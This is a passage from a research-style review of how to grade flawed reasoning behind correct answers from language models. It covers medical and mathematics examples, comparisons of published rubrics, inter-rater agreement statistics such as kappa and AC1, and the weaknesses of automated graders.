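The smallest model did worst, but the samples are too small to separate the other three. The extra medical training in MedGemma, a version of Gemma, made no clear difference. The rates also depend on counting whole answers, since one bad reason is enough to fail an answer that gives several. The grader failed only 11% to 21% of the individual reasons for rejecting an option.

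In one question, a former smoker with chronic lung disease had recently developed clubbed fingertips, and the candidate had to choose the most plausible cause. MedGemma correctly chose lung cancer. It rejected pulmonary fibrosis because fibrosis "is not usually associated with digital clubbing", but fibrosis is a classic cause. The physician's reason was that the other conditions don't produce clubbing so suddenly.

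It is debatable whether this error is decisive. If the case for lung cancer is strong enough alone, the false remark about fibrosis is incidental. But the question asks for the most plausible cause, which means comparing the options, and MedGemma excluded a serious alternative on false grounds. The same belief could lead to a wrong diagnosis in a patient whose fingertips had changed slowly because of fibrosis. The study didn't separate decisive errors from incidental ones, so the 13% to 38% probably includes both.

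The models' confidence in right answers was about the same whether they had rejected an option for a bad reason or given sound reasons throughout. The average difference was at most two percentage points, and for three of the four models, confidence was slightly higher in the answers with a bad reason. Raising the penalty for wrong answers would therefore not have screened these answers out.

Asking for reasons also changed the answers. On the same 108 questions, Gemma's accuracy fell from 77% when it gave only a number to 62% when it had to explain every option, and the other models lost 4 or 5 points. The answers given with reasons therefore differ somewhat from those an answer-only test would score.

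The grader also made mistakes, particularly on negatively worded options. One question asked which statement about advanced diabetic kidney disease was true, and a false option said that heavy protein loss in the urine was unlikely. Gemma rejected this option because such protein loss is likely, the same reason the physician gave. The grader marked the reasoning as wrong for three of the four models, apparently because it misread an argument against a negative statement. Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues note that such errors inflate the rate for every model. No physician checked the grader's labels, so the size of the effect is unknown.

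Giving the grader a physician's commentary was still a sensible precaution. In *Automating expert-level medical reasoning evaluation of large language models*, Zhou, Xie and colleagues (2025) had experts write step-by-step reasoning for 500 medical questions and then score the reasoning of twelve models. The experts' average scores for each model ranged from 0.45 to 0.76. A language model that graded without the expert reasoning gave every model between 0.82 and 0.91, and its scores barely tracked the experts'. When it was given the expert reasoning, its scores fell to between 0.48 and 0.77 and tracked the experts' closely. In the kidney question, however, the grader was given the physician's matching reason and still marked the models wrong.

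## Writing a rubric for flawed reasoning

A grader who has an expert's commentary still needs to know which faults count. Suppose a question asks for the smallest value of x + 9/x when x is positive. A model correctly answers 6, with this working:

1. At x = 1, the value is 9.
2. That was a mistake: 1 + 9 = 10, so the value at x = 1 is 10.
3. The smallest value occurs where the two terms are equal, so x = 9/x, which gives x = 3.
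4. The smallest value is therefore 3 + 3 = 6.

Step 2 corrects the error in step 1. Step 3 is true, but the model gives no reason for it. It could have proved the step in one line, since x + 9/x − 6 is the square of √x − 3/√x, and a square is never negative. Several published rubrics would fail this solution, but for different reasons, and some would pass it if it had only one of the two faults.

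### The whole argument, each step or the first false step

With the simplest rubric, the grader gives one verdict on the whole solution. Wang and colleagues used this form when they asked language models to look for flaws and answer only "True" or "False". Such a verdict is quick to give but hard to check, because it doesn't show what the grader objected to.

Judging every step gives more detail, but the grader then needs a rule for steps that build on an earlier mistake. Zheng and colleagues give the example of a model that finds x = 2 instead of x = 3 and then does valid algebra with the wrong value. In *Reference-Free Evaluation of Reasoning in Open-Ended Question Answering*, Kohli, Zhou and colleagues (2026) told language models grading olympiad mathematics to fail every step that rests on an earlier error. Under that rule, if five later steps use x = 2, one mistake produces six failures.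 Zheng and colleagues avoided this problem by having experts mark only the earliest error.

Yeadon and colleagues also had annotators mark the first false step, which spared them from judging which error mattered most. In one practice example, a body falls from height R, but the solution uses 2R from step 2 onwards, and a separate mistake in step 7 determines the final number. The annotator must mark step 2. In the solution for x + 9/x, the annotator must mark step 1, even though no later step uses the value at x = 1. The first false step is easier to identify than the most serious one, but it may be trivial.

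Judging each step separately can also miss a flaw in the reasoning as a whole. Kohli and colleagues had two physicians label a model's reasoning about 40 real cases in children's urology. One patient had a mild varicocele (enlarged veins in the scrotum) and a narrowed urethral opening. The model mentioned both, then moved towards reassurance without further imaging. A physician judged this the wrong direction because the next steps should have included an assessment of urine flow and follow-up imaging. The researchers traced which claims supported which, and found that the case supported the model's remark that the varicocele was relevant but not the plausible claims behind its recommendation.

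A rubric needs to ask for a verdict on the whole argument as well as the location of the first false step. The verdict should answer a specific question, such as whether the steps establish the answer. In a pilot study, Yeadon and colleagues also asked annotators to judge each solution's coherence. Annotators gave the same rating 92% of the time, so the researchers dropped the coherence rating.

### Missing steps

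Zheng and colleagues fail a solution for a missing justification that affects its validity, but Yeadon and colleagues do not count an omission alone against it. Wang and colleagues also fail a solution for any "jump in reasoning", meaning the omission of an essential step or calculation.

Wang and colleagues failed one solution for a jump in its reasoning. The competition problem asked for the ratio of two large sums. Llama 3.1 70B wrote seven steps with headings about deriving a formula, simplifying it and calculating the ratio, but none of the steps contains a formula. The last line gives the right answer, 245. The solution might pass under the rubric of Yeadon and colleagues because almost nothing in it is false. A strict annotator could still object to the words "Using the calculated number of pairs", because the model never calculated that number.

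Counting every omission as a flaw would be too strict, since all proofs leave something out. Mang and colleagues noticed that o4-mini often wrote very brief working, which may have raised its rate of flawed reasoning. Ren and colleagues tell their automated graders to match the required rigour to the level of the question. One way to apply this is to count a step as missing only if a reader at that level could not fill it in by routine work. In an exam on inequalities, the reason for step 3 is the hard part, so the model has to give it. In an engineering problem where finding the minimum is a minor calculation, most readers would accept step 3 without the reason.

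An answer can include text that resembles a missing step without supplying it. One model in Ren and colleagues' study claimed to have checked exhaustively that a number was prime, but the number equals 23² × 1,867. The automated grader accepted the claim, and a human expert disproved it by doing the arithmetic. The researchers then tightened their grading instructions. Under the stricter instructions, citing an equation number from a paper does not count as deriving the equation, and openly assuming that "the key inequality holds for general n" does not excuse a model from proving it.

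### Repaired and harmless errors

Yeadon and colleagues let a model try an approach and abandon it without penalty, but a false statement made along the way counts as an error even if the model later corrects it. Annotators in the pilot disagreed most about these exploratory passages. Excusing the eight solutions whose errors were exploratory or later corrected would reduce the share of right answers with an error from 15.6% to 10.4%.

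Mang and colleagues excuse self-corrected errors, and their grading instructions give the example "1+1=3 wait, 1+1=2". Zheng and colleagues' definition of an error doesn't mention self-correction. Excusing corrected errors seems right when the aim is to judge the argument, because the model has withdrawn the false statement and the answer doesn't rest on it.

But a model needs to explain why it changed a value. In the solution that went from x = −827 to x = 73 without explanation, the model replaced a wrong number with the right one without fixing the reasoning behind it. Mang and colleagues' instructions list this case as a flaw. Ren and colleagues have a similar rule for cases where a model's own check fails and the model dismisses the difference as "likely rounding".

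Other errors stay in the solution but are harmless. Mang and colleagues count these, as do Yeadon and colleagues. Wang and colleagues let annotators ignore minor errors that do not affect the final answer. Taken literally, this exemption is too broad, because every solution in question has the right final answer. Wang and colleagues clearly meant something narrower, since they count a calculation error even when another error offsets it. They also failed a solution that gave ∛4 + ∛2 + 1 as about 3.32 instead of about 3.85, although the problem needed only the whole-number part, which is 3 either way.

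A clearer test is to correct one mistake wherever it occurs, leave the rest of the solution alone, and see whether the answer still follows. Correcting 3.32 to 3.85 still gives 3, so that error is incidental. If a solution calculates 12 × 15 as 130 + 50, correcting 130 to 120 gives 170 instead of 180, so that error is decisive.

The table applies five rubrics to the solution for x + 9/x and to versions of it with only one of the two faults, assuming that the question tests the proof missing from step 3.

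| Rubric | Both faults | Missing proof only | Repaired slip only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | Flawed | Flawed | Unclear |
| Wang and colleagues | Flawed | Flawed | Probably sound |
| Mang and colleagues | Flawed | Flawed | Sound |
| Ren and colleagues | Shortcut | Shortcut | No shortcut |
| Yeadon and colleagues | Flawed | Sound | Flawed |

When a solution has only one fault, Yeadon and colleagues' rubric scores it the opposite way from the three rubrics above. A model that writes short, careful solutions with gaps will score well under their rubric and badly under the other three. The reverse will tend to be true of a model that thinks aloud and corrects itself.

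### Three tests for a shortcut

A grader may also meet a valid method that the rubric's writer did not expect. Ren and colleagues accept any method that experts would consider legitimate for the question, whether or not it resembles the reference solution. To decide whether a solution takes a shortcut, they use three tests:

- whether the suspect move replaces an essential step that the question tests;
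- whether it bypasses the ability in question, as opposed to using that ability in a different way;
- whether the reasoning establishes the answer, or only shows that a candidate fits some of the conditions.

The same technique can pass or fail depending on its role in the solution, as their paired examples show.

| Technique | Shortcut | Legitimate use |
|---|---|---|
| Testing candidates | The model recalls an answer and checks that it fits, but doesn't rule out others | Trial is an accepted method and the check is conclusive |
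| Using a known formula | The model asserts the formula it should have derived | The model cites an established theorem that the question allows, and applies it correctly |
| Looking at cases | The model draws a general conclusion from a few cases | The model covers every relevant case or proves the general claim |
| Computing numerically | The model searches for a number it should have derived | The model checks a result it has already derived |
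| Simplifying the problem | The model silently drops a condition | The model states and justifies an approximation that the task permits |

Two chemistry solutions illustrate the first row. The one that identified a thallium salt from memory fails all three tests. Identifying the salt was the whole task, the model recalled the answer instead of working from the data, and checking one percentage did not exclude the other salts. The model in the other solution also tested candidates, but it first narrowed them down by using the data to derive an equation linking two unknown masses. It then tried iron, checked every condition and used the equation to rule out the alternatives.

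The tests are harder to apply when a search proves the answer. Ren and colleagues introduce shortcuts with a model that tries numbers until it finds the roots of a quadratic equation, yet their paired examples list trial roots as legitimate. For x² − 5x + 6 = 0, trying whole numbers gives 2 and 3, which is a complete argument because a quadratic has at most two roots. Ren and colleagues hold that the search for six consecutive primes fails the third test, but that search also proves its answer, so any objection to it has to rest on the other two tests.

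Those two tests require the grader to know what the question is meant to test. Ren and colleagues' automated graders had to infer this from the problem and the solution. On questions that test knowledge, an early version flagged 75.5% of solutions because it treated recall as a shortcut when recall was the intended method. It also mistook some complete case analyses for brute-force searches. A rubric that names the tested step and any kind of search that would settle the question should prevent some of these errors.

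### Text that argues for a different option

Suppose a model's reasoning concludes that 21 is prime, but the model chooses 23, the right answer. A rubric can handle this by labeling the answer and the reasoning independently, as Yeadon and colleagues had their annotators do. The answer is correct, but the reasoning fails because it doesn't lead to 23. They also count false claims about a solution's own earlier steps as errors, so a closing line such as "therefore 23" would count as one because it implies that those steps led to 23.

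The grader should not correct the text by guessing what the model meant. If sound reasoning leads to 23 but the model enters 21, the answer is wrong but the reasoning before it is still sound. Recording a mismatch between reasoning and answer separately from other flaws lets a researcher check later whether the scoring program misread the answer.

### Rubrics for individual problems

With only general rules, the grader has to work out what a valid argument for each question must contain. Mang and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro write a separate ten-point rubric for each of several thousand problems. Their instructions include a model rubric for proving that the points (0, 0), (4, 0), (4, 4) and (0, 4) form a square. It gives 1 point for stating a strategy, 6 for establishing the necessary properties and 3 for drawing the conclusion. A student may work with sides, angles or diagonals, but proving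 only that the four sides are equal does not earn full marks, because that is true of any rhombus. The instructions ban vague criteria such as "rigor" and "clear thinking", and require actions that a grader can observe, such as writing the distance formula correctly.

The researchers dropped problems on which Gemini's answer differed from the answer key. Gemini then graded solutions against the rubrics, giving a reason before each score and adding up the points. The researchers then trained a much smaller model to reproduce Gemini's totals. Its reward was 1 minus a tenth of the difference between its score and Gemini's, so a score of 7 where Gemini had given 9 earned 0.8.

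A rubric of this kind for x + 9/x might give 1 point for the strategy, 3 for proving that the value is never below 6, 3 for showing that it equals 6 at x = 3, and 3 for the conclusion. The four-step solution would lose the 3 points for the proof and perhaps some of the points for the conclusion, so it would score 5 to 7 out of 10. The grader would deduct nothing for the repaired slip.

Partial marks show how much of a solution works, but a high total does not guarantee that all of it does. Of the solutions the small model scored 10, 17.6% were flawed, compared with 98.2% of those that scored 0. When Mang and colleagues needed a yes-or-no verdict, they treated any solution scoring below 10 as flawed.

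The format has other weaknesses. A point for stating the strategy rewards presentation, so a short valid proof with no introduction could lose that point. The rubric's quality also depends on how well its writer understands the problem. Gemini missed the alternative arrangement in the problem about two rectangles, so a rubric it wrote might well miss that arrangement too.

Markers at mathematical olympiads also use a scheme for each problem, but they are usually harder on solutions that lack the main idea. Each problem at the International Mathematical Olympiad is worth 7 points. Markers typically deduct a little for small gaps in an essentially complete solution, and give an incomplete one a point or two if it makes real progress. An answer without a proof earns little or nothing. If the proof missing from step 3 were the main difficulty, the solution for x + 9/x would probably get 1 or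 2 out of 7.

### General checklists

A checklist applies the same criteria to every question. In *MedGuideX* (Shen, Cao and colleagues, 2026), two physicians compared explanations from the paper's own medical model, MedGuideX-9B, with those from GPT-5 on 30 cases that both models had diagnosed correctly. For each pair, the physicians judged separately which explanation was more faithful to the evidence, more valid, more complete and clearer. Leaving out ties, they preferred MedGuideX for completeness 92% of the time but for clarity only 52%. Separating the criteria kept good presentation from being counted as good reasoning. However, a comparison can't show whether the preferred explanation is sound, since both may be flawed.

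Shen and colleagues also measured, for each case, the share of steps in a clinician's written reasoning that a model's explanation included. MedGuideX included 63% and GPT-5 51%. This is useful for finding omissions, but it can penalise a model that reaches the diagnosis by a different valid route. Mang and colleagues tried to avoid that problem by telling Gemini not to write criteria for particular methods.

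### Uncertain text and uncertain graders

In Kohli and colleagues' study, physicians labeled each segment of reasoning as correct, incorrect, partially true, or hedging/inconclusive. The last label describes the model's text, not the physician's doubt. The researchers scored only "correct" segments as acceptable, because a hedged or partially true statement can still mislead a doctor who trusts it without review.

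That is a reasonable rule for finding text that needs no review, but it can penalise a model for accurately reporting that the evidence is weak. If the test results fit two conditions equally well, "it could be either" is the right conclusion. A rubric can allow for this by having graders check whether the model's stated confidence matches the evidence.

Graders also need a way to record doubt. Mang and colleagues' annotators discarded four problems that were too hard for them or whose solutions they could not interpret with confidence. Discarding such cases makes the remaining labels more reliable but excludes many of the hardest solutions. If graders can answer "cannot tell", a study can report how many solutions they were unable to judge.

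### A model rubric

Under the rubric below, a grader marks the final answer separately, then gives the reasoning one of four verdicts: sound, sound apart from an incidental error, flawed, or cannot tell. The number of points for each verdict is a separate decision. The solution for x + 9/x is rated flawed because of step 3 alone.

| Instruction to the grader | Case that justifies it |
|---|---|
| Before grading, write down which step the question tests and what would settle it. | Trying whole numbers fully solves x² − 5x + 6 = 0, but may not be the skill the question tests. |
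| Take the final answer as written. Fail reasoning that does not lead to it. | The model argues that 21 is prime and chooses 23. |
| Note the first false statement, then judge the whole argument separately. | The first error, a height of 2R, is not the one that determines the answer. |
| Fail a solution that omits the tested step, or any step a reader at that level could not easily supply. | Llama's seven steps contain no formula. |
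| Check any claim that the argument relies on, including claims to have checked something. | The "prime" number equals 23² × 1,867. |
| Excuse an error that the model withdraws, if it gives a reason for the new result. | Step 2 corrects 9 to 10 by redoing the sum, but nothing explains the change from −827 to 73. |
| Correct each remaining error in turn. If the answer no longer follows, the error is decisive and the solution fails. Otherwise, record it as incidental. | Correcting 130 to 120 breaks the calculation of 12 × 15, but correcting 3.32 to 3.85 still gives 3. |
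| Accept any valid method, but require a tested candidate to be the only one possible. | The iron solution rules out the alternatives, and the thallium solution does not. |
| Accept hedging that matches the evidence. | Two conditions fit the test results equally well. |
| Answer "cannot tell" if you cannot follow or check the argument. | Mang and colleagues' annotators had to discard four problems. |

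## How far human graders agree

Two careful graders can apply the same rubric to the same solution and reach different verdicts. One may miss an error that the other notices, or they may disagree about whether a step is wrong. Most published rates of flawed reasoning depend on human labels, either directly or because researchers used them to check an automated grader. It therefore matters how often a second person would give the same label.

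### Raw agreement, kappa and AC1

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of solutions on which two graders give the same verdict. Suppose two graders read the same 100 solutions, all with correct final answers, and each flags 10 for flawed reasoning. Five solutions get flags from both graders, each grader flags five more that the other passes, and both pass the remaining 85. They agree on 5 + 85 = 90 solutions, so raw agreement is 90%.

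They would often agree even if they flagged solutions at random. Two graders who each flag a random 10% will both flag 1% of solutions and both pass 81%, which makes 82% agreement by chance. Cohen's kappa measures how far the graders got from chance towards perfect agreement:

kappa = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at the level of chance and negative for agreement worse than chance. Researchers often describe kappa values with labels from Landis and Koch, who called values from 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate" and those from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial". *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes that Landis and Koch acknowledged these boundaries were arbitrary.

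A low kappa despite high raw agreement is called the kappa paradox. According to *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, it tends to arise when one of two verdicts accounts for more than 60% of cases, and AC1, a measure devised by the statistician Kilem Gwet, is then better. AC1 uses the same formula as kappa but estimates chance agreement as 2q(1 − q), where q is the average share of solutions that the graders flag. Here q is 0.1, so chance agreement is 0.18 and AC1 is (0.90 − 0.18) / (1 − 0.18) = 0.88.

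Kappa and AC1 differ in how they treat the 85 solutions that both graders passed. Kappa discounts most of them as chance agreement, because two people who rarely flag anything will usually both pass a solution. AC1 assumes that graders guess only on hard cases, and that hard cases are few when nearly all verdicts are the same, so it counts most of the shared passes as real agreement.

Both measures look different in two other cases with the same raw agreement.

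| 100 correct answers | Both flag | One flags | Neither flags | Raw agreement | Kappa | AC1 | Chance that a flag is shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare flaws, half the flags shared | 5 | 10 | 85 | 90% | 0.44 | 0.88 | 50% |
| Rare flaws, no flags shared | 0 | 10 | 90 | 90% | −0.05 | 0.89 | 0% |
| Common flaws | 45 | 10 | 45 | 90% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 90% |

In the middle row, each grader flags five solutions, with none in common. AC1 is still slightly higher than in the top row, while kappa falls below zero, as it also does in one of the examples in *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*. AC1 may suit a study in which a shared pass is as informative as a shared flag. But when the purpose is to find flawed reasoning among right answers, AC1 can be high even if the graders never agree on which solutions are flawed.

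The last column is easier to interpret than either coefficient. In the top row, if one grader flags a solution, there is a 50% chance that the other does too. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* also recommends checking agreement separately for each category. A study should also publish the counts in the table so that readers can calculate any measure they prefer. The counts also show how little evidence there may be. With 100 solutions and so few flags, the 95% interval for a kappa of 0.44 runs from roughly 0.1 to 0.8.

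Kappa and AC1 are not interchangeable. In *A comparison of Cohen’s Kappa and Gwet’s AC1*, one pair of clinicians diagnosing a personality disorder had a kappa of 0.565 and an AC1 of 0.757. The paper applies Landis and Koch's labels to both, so the pair's agreement is "moderate" by kappa and "substantial" by AC1. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns against using those labels for AC1.

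Raw agreement doesn't show how much graders agree beyond chance. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025), which examines models' reasoning on familiar puzzles, reports that its three annotators agreed 89% to 93% of the time and calls this high consistency. At the average of 90.7%, kappa would be about 0.81 if the annotators flagged half of what they judged, but only 0.48 if they flagged a tenth. The annotators also had instructions to mark an error when in doubt, and a shared rule like this can raise agreement without making anyone better at finding errors.

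Human graders can disagree often even on grade-school mathematics. Uesato and colleagues reported that their outcome-trained model had an error rate of 7.9% counting only solutions that both annotators flagged, and 31.7% counting those that at least one flagged, so the two agreed on 76.2% of the solutions. If they flagged equally often, kappa was only about 0.25, and each annotator flagged about 40% of the solutions the other flagged.

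### Six physics annotators

Yeadon and colleagues measured agreement in a pilot before labelling their physics solutions. The lead author marked nine solutions to three questions as worked examples and recorded a training video. Six annotators then independently judged 18 solutions to six other questions. Pairs of annotators agreed less as the judgement became more specific.

| Judgement | Average agreement between pairs |
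|---|---|
| Whether the final answer is correct | 93.0% |
| Whether the solution contains an error | 85.9% |
| The first false step, to within one step | 64.3% |
| The exact first false step | 43.4% |

Some of the disagreement about which step contains the first error is harmless. Yeadon and colleagues found that two neighbouring steps were often both defensible choices, as when a model sets up a wrong equation in one step and draws a false conclusion from it in the next. But even when choices one step apart counted as agreement, graders disagreed in more than a third of the comparisons.

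The coherence ratings in the pilot were nearly uniform, so they couldn't distinguish good solutions from bad ones, even though the graders appeared to agree very closely. The researchers also dropped a question about the type of error because 74.5% of the 98 judgements fell into two categories.

Exploratory reasoning caused the most disagreement. Suppose a model wonders whether energy is conserved, writes down the wrong formula for kinetic energy, and then abandons the approach. One annotator may treat the passage as scratch work, while another marks the formula as the first false step. Both saw the wrong formula, but they disagree about whether the solution contains an error and where it is. The researchers settle such disputes by counting a false claim as an error even in an abandoned attempt.

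The 85.9% probably overstates how well people agree on correct answers with flawed reasoning. Annotators who see a wrong final answer know there is likely an error somewhere, and in the main study 83 of the 107 solutions with errors had wrong answers. The lead author had to settle the label for 16 of the 24 solutions with a right answer and an error, compared with 26 of the other 213. If the pilot had the same mix as the main study, only about two of its 18 solutions combined a right answer with an error, too few to measure agreement on them.

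The main study can't show how often human graders agree with each other, because hardly any solution had two human labels. Its physicists returned 204 annotations of 198 solutions. The study does allow a comparison between the physicists and the debating language models. In 79.3% of the solutions that both had labelled, they agreed on whether there was an error. When both named a step, they chose the same one 51.4% of the time, compared with 15.1% for steps chosen at random.

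### What happens to disputed solutions

Zheng and colleagues discarded about 30% of the solutions they collected for *ProcessBench* because no three experts gave the same verdict. Three doctoral-level experts judged each solution, and a fourth and then a fifth joined only if they disagreed. All of them had passed an exam and completed a tutorial, but they still hesitated over olympiad problems when they didn't know the right approach, so the researchers gave them reference solutions.

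The table gives the share of the remaining solutions on which the first three experts all agreed. It includes solutions with wrong final answers.

| Benchmark | Labelled sound | Labelled flawed | All kept solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 95.9% | 66.7% | 80.8% |
| MATH | 91.9% | 59.4% | 72.6% |
| OlympiadBench | 85.0% | 52.8% | 63.7% |
| Omni-MATH | 80.1% | 47.8% | 55.6% |

Agreement falls steadily with difficulty. It is lower for flawed solutions partly because the experts had to choose the same step, whereas there is only one way to call a solution sound. These figures exclude the discarded solutions. When those are included, the first three experts agreed on only about 46% of the solutions they read.

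Discarding disputed solutions can make flawed reasoning look rarer than it is. Suppose that out of 100 right answers, 60 have sound reasoning, 10 have flawed reasoning and 30 are disputed. The rate of flawed reasoning among the 70 undisputed solutions is 14%, but if half the disputed solutions are flawed, the true rate is 25%. The rule in *ProcessBench* could even remove a solution that every expert considered flawed. If two experts place the error in step 2, two in step 3 and one in step 5, no step gets the three votes needed to keep the solution.

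Leaving disputed cases out of a test can make an automated grader look better than it is. Suppose 30% of cases are disputed, and the grader is right on 95% of the clear cases and 60% of the disputed ones. It would score 95% on a test without the disputed cases, but it is right on only 84.5% of the full set. There is still a good reason to leave them out, since wrong labels penalise a grader for being right. A fair compromise is to report results on the clear cases and publish the disputed ones separately with every expert's verdict.

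The same selection can inflate the agreement figure. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) asks people to find the critical error in records of AI agents at work. For one set of long, code-heavy records, it includes only the 86 on which at least two of three annotators chose the same step, and reports a kappa of 0.674 for them. Including the records on which all three annotators disagreed would have lowered the figure.

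A majority vote can also overlook a real error. In *ProcessBench*, 19.9% of the Omni-MATH solutions labelled sound needed a fourth or fifth expert, so at least one person had marked an error in each of them. Some of those people were probably mistaken, but if one expert finds a subtle false step and three others miss it, the vote gives the wrong label.

### Marks for olympiad proofs

*The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) contains 5,062 model-written proofs, which 13 judges marked correct or incorrect. The judges had competed at the International Mathematical Olympiad or reached the final stages of selection for it. About 10% of the proofs went to two judges each, and the pairs agreed 90.4% of the time. A coordinator reviewed the disagreements and found that most occurred because one judge had missed an error, which clearer instructions could not have prevented.

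Raw agreement is almost the same here as in the example with 100 answers, but here it is much stronger evidence that graders agree beyond chance. About 43% of the proofs in the collection were correct. If the share was similar among the double-graded proofs, chance agreement was about 51% and kappa was about 0.80.

Dekoninck and colleagues also estimate how often a single judge is wrong. Two judges agree when both are right or both are wrong. If each errs independently with probability p, the agreement rate of 90.4% gives (1 − p)² + p² = 0.904, so p is about 5%. Independence is doubtful, because judges are likely to miss the same subtle errors. If they do, they agree on the wrong verdict, and the true error rate is above 5%.

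A 5% error rate would also be more troublesome if flaws were rare. If 2% of right answers were flawed and a grader erred 5% of the time on both sound and flawed solutions, the grader would flag about seven of every 100 right answers, and about five of those flags would be false alarms.

Other studies used the olympiad scale of 0 to 7, on which graders can differ by one point or by several. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025), experts graded 435 proofs written by language models. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026), people or a language model inserted errors into correct proofs.

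| Study | Proofs graded twice | Same mark | Within one point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | About 180 | – | 87.5% |
| Ospanov and colleagues, errors inserted by people | 48 | 58% | 85% |
| Ospanov and colleagues, errors inserted by a model | 50 | 51% | 100% |

Ospanov and colleagues also report a weighted kappa, in which a gap of two points counts four times as much as a gap of one. It was 0.76 for errors inserted by people and 0.78 for those inserted by a model. This is fairly good agreement, but it may not apply to natural mistakes, because each inserted error was designed to match a particular deduction in the marking scheme.

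Agreement within one point is too lenient a measure when the question is whether reasoning is flawed. One of the marking schemes used by Ma and colleagues deducts a single point for minor gaps, so graders who give 7 and 6 may disagree about whether the proof has a gap at all. To resolve disputes, Ma and colleagues required experts who differed by more than one point to agree on whether the proof was incorrect (0), partial (1 to 3), nearly complete (4 to 6) or fully correct (7). A difference between 6 and 7 did not trigger this step, although it matters most for identifying flawed reasoning.

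### Physicians and single labels

The best medical figures come from a small check by Jin and colleagues, who had additional physicians judge GPT-4V's explanations for 34 internal medicine cases. Agreement between graders (kappa) was 0.470 for the image descriptions, 0.562 for the medical knowledge and 0.698 for the reasoning. When the physicians answered the quiz questions themselves, without reference books, kappa for their chosen options was 0.523.

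Physicians with better quiz scores found more flaws, with a correlation of 0.92 between the two rankings. Better-informed physicians may be better at finding flaws, or GPT-4V may have made more mistakes in some specialties than in others. These explanations are hard to separate because the main analysis used a different physician for each specialty, and only one. Using two per specialty would have helped.

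Ren and colleagues also had one expert label each of the 300 solutions for shortcuts. The 21 experts worked in their own fields, did not know the automated grader's verdicts, and later reviewed their own labels. Self-review can catch slips, but it does not show whether a colleague would have given the same label. This omission is serious for shortcuts because the label depends on what the expert thinks a question is meant to test.

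Without knowing how well experts agree with each other, it is hard to interpret their agreement with an automated grader. The first version of Ren and colleagues' grader had a kappa of 0.62 with the experts in mathematics, 0.37 in physics and 0.16 in chemistry. They attribute the low figure in chemistry mainly to the grader's limited ability, and their review of individual disagreements supports this. But if two chemists would have reached a kappa of only 0.3 with each other, the grader was closer to human performance than it appears. Ren and colleagues list the single labels as one source of the remaining disagreement.

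Several rounds of review don't necessarily measure how often graders agree. For *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), annotators labelled 1,860 steps in 200 solutions, and the labels then went through three rounds of human review. The work took over 500 hours, an average of more than two and a half hours per solution. This probably produced better labels than a single pass, but a reviewer who sees someone else's label is more likely to choose it than one who labels the step independently. Agreement between independent graders can be measured only by comparing labels they assigned without seeing each other's.

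### Planning human grading

A pilot is most useful if it includes cases that are likely to be hard to grade. A random sample may contain few right answers with suspect reasoning, so researchers should deliberately add some, along with abandoned attempts, corrected slips and missing justifications. In their pilot, Dekoninck and colleagues had four judges grade about 300 proofs, with about 35% graded twice, and then revised the instructions. Ma and colleagues had two experts grade the same 108 solutions and discuss their differences. Researchers should change the rubric when graders disagree about a rule and add a second reader when a grader overlooks an error.

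Double grading should continue after the pilot, but it can cover just a share of the solutions, depending on the size of the study. Ten per cent was enough for Dekoninck and colleagues because it came to about 500 proofs, which makes their 90.4% agreement rate accurate to within about three points. In a study of 300 solutions, 10% is 30, and an agreement rate of 90% could be off by 11 points. If flaws are rare, it is better to double-grade a larger share of the flagged solutions than of the passed ones, and weight the results to match the full set.

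Agreement figures also depend on which solutions are graded twice. Ma and colleagues double-graded every problem from 2025 and every problem from two of their six competitions. The 36 problems from the Putnam, an American undergraduate competition, make up a quarter of the set, but none were double-graded, so the 87.5% agreement figure doesn't cover them.

Graders should record a verdict before they see anyone else's, including a language model's. The judges in *The Open Proof Corpus* were eventually given a list of possible problems in each proof, written by OpenAI's o4-mini without an overall verdict. They said the list made them faster and more accurate. Dekoninck and colleagues found no significant change in how often the judges agreed with o4-mini, but two judges who read the same list may still catch and miss the same errors. Withholding such help is safer when the labels will later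 be used to test automated graders, and the researchers did withhold it in experiments where a language model selected the proofs.

An adjudicator should settle a dispute by checking the alleged false step rather than counting votes. A false step is an error even if only one grader noticed it, and the rubric determines whether it matters. Hiding who proposed each label, as Yeadon and colleagues did, keeps the adjudicator from deferring to a senior colleague or a preferred model. It doesn't remove the adjudicator's own bias, so a second adjudicator should review a sample, particularly when one person decides most of the important cases. Researchers should keep the original verdicts, because agreement calculated after discussion is close to 100% by design.

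Graders also need to be able to solve the problems they judge, or at least follow a full solution. Dekoninck and colleagues gave undergraduate problems only to judges qualified to grade them, and let judges abstain from a proof or mark a verdict as uncertain. A reference solution makes grading easier, but Yeadon and colleagues acknowledge that access to the reference answer may have made subtle errors easier to miss when the model's answer was right. Graders could reduce this risk by judging the reasoning before they see the reference answer, then revising their verdict if needed and recording both versions.

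## Automated graders and the influence of a correct answer

Expert graders are too slow and costly for large studies, so researchers usually leave most of the reading to automated graders. Many of these can solve the problems themselves, and when a solution's final answer matches their own, they often miss or fail to penalize faults in the steps before it.

### Right answers with planted flaws

Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, built 1,001 solutions that have the right answer but flawed reasoning. They took sound solutions to problems from GSM8K, MATH and *ProcessBench*, and gave each one of four flaws:

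- a premise deleted from the question, so that the solution uses a fact the question no longer gives (258 solutions);
- steps in a random order (259);
- an essential step deleted (228);
- a circular argument in academic language, written by Gemini 3 Flash (256).

Nine language models graded these solutions from 0 to 3, where 3 meant no flaw. The models had a rubric and six worked examples but no answer key, and any grade below 3 counted as catching the flaw. They also solved the original problems and graded two control sets of 861 solutions each, one with sound reasoning and right answers, the other with flawed reasoning and wrong answers.

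The models solved at least 94.7% of the problems. They also graded well when the answer was a reliable guide to the reasoning, giving full marks to at least 90.5% of the sound solutions and catching at least 97.4% of the flawed solutions with wrong answers. They caught far fewer of the flawed solutions with right answers.

| Grader | Flawed solutions with right answers caught |
|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 25.2% |
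| GPT-5 | 51.6% |
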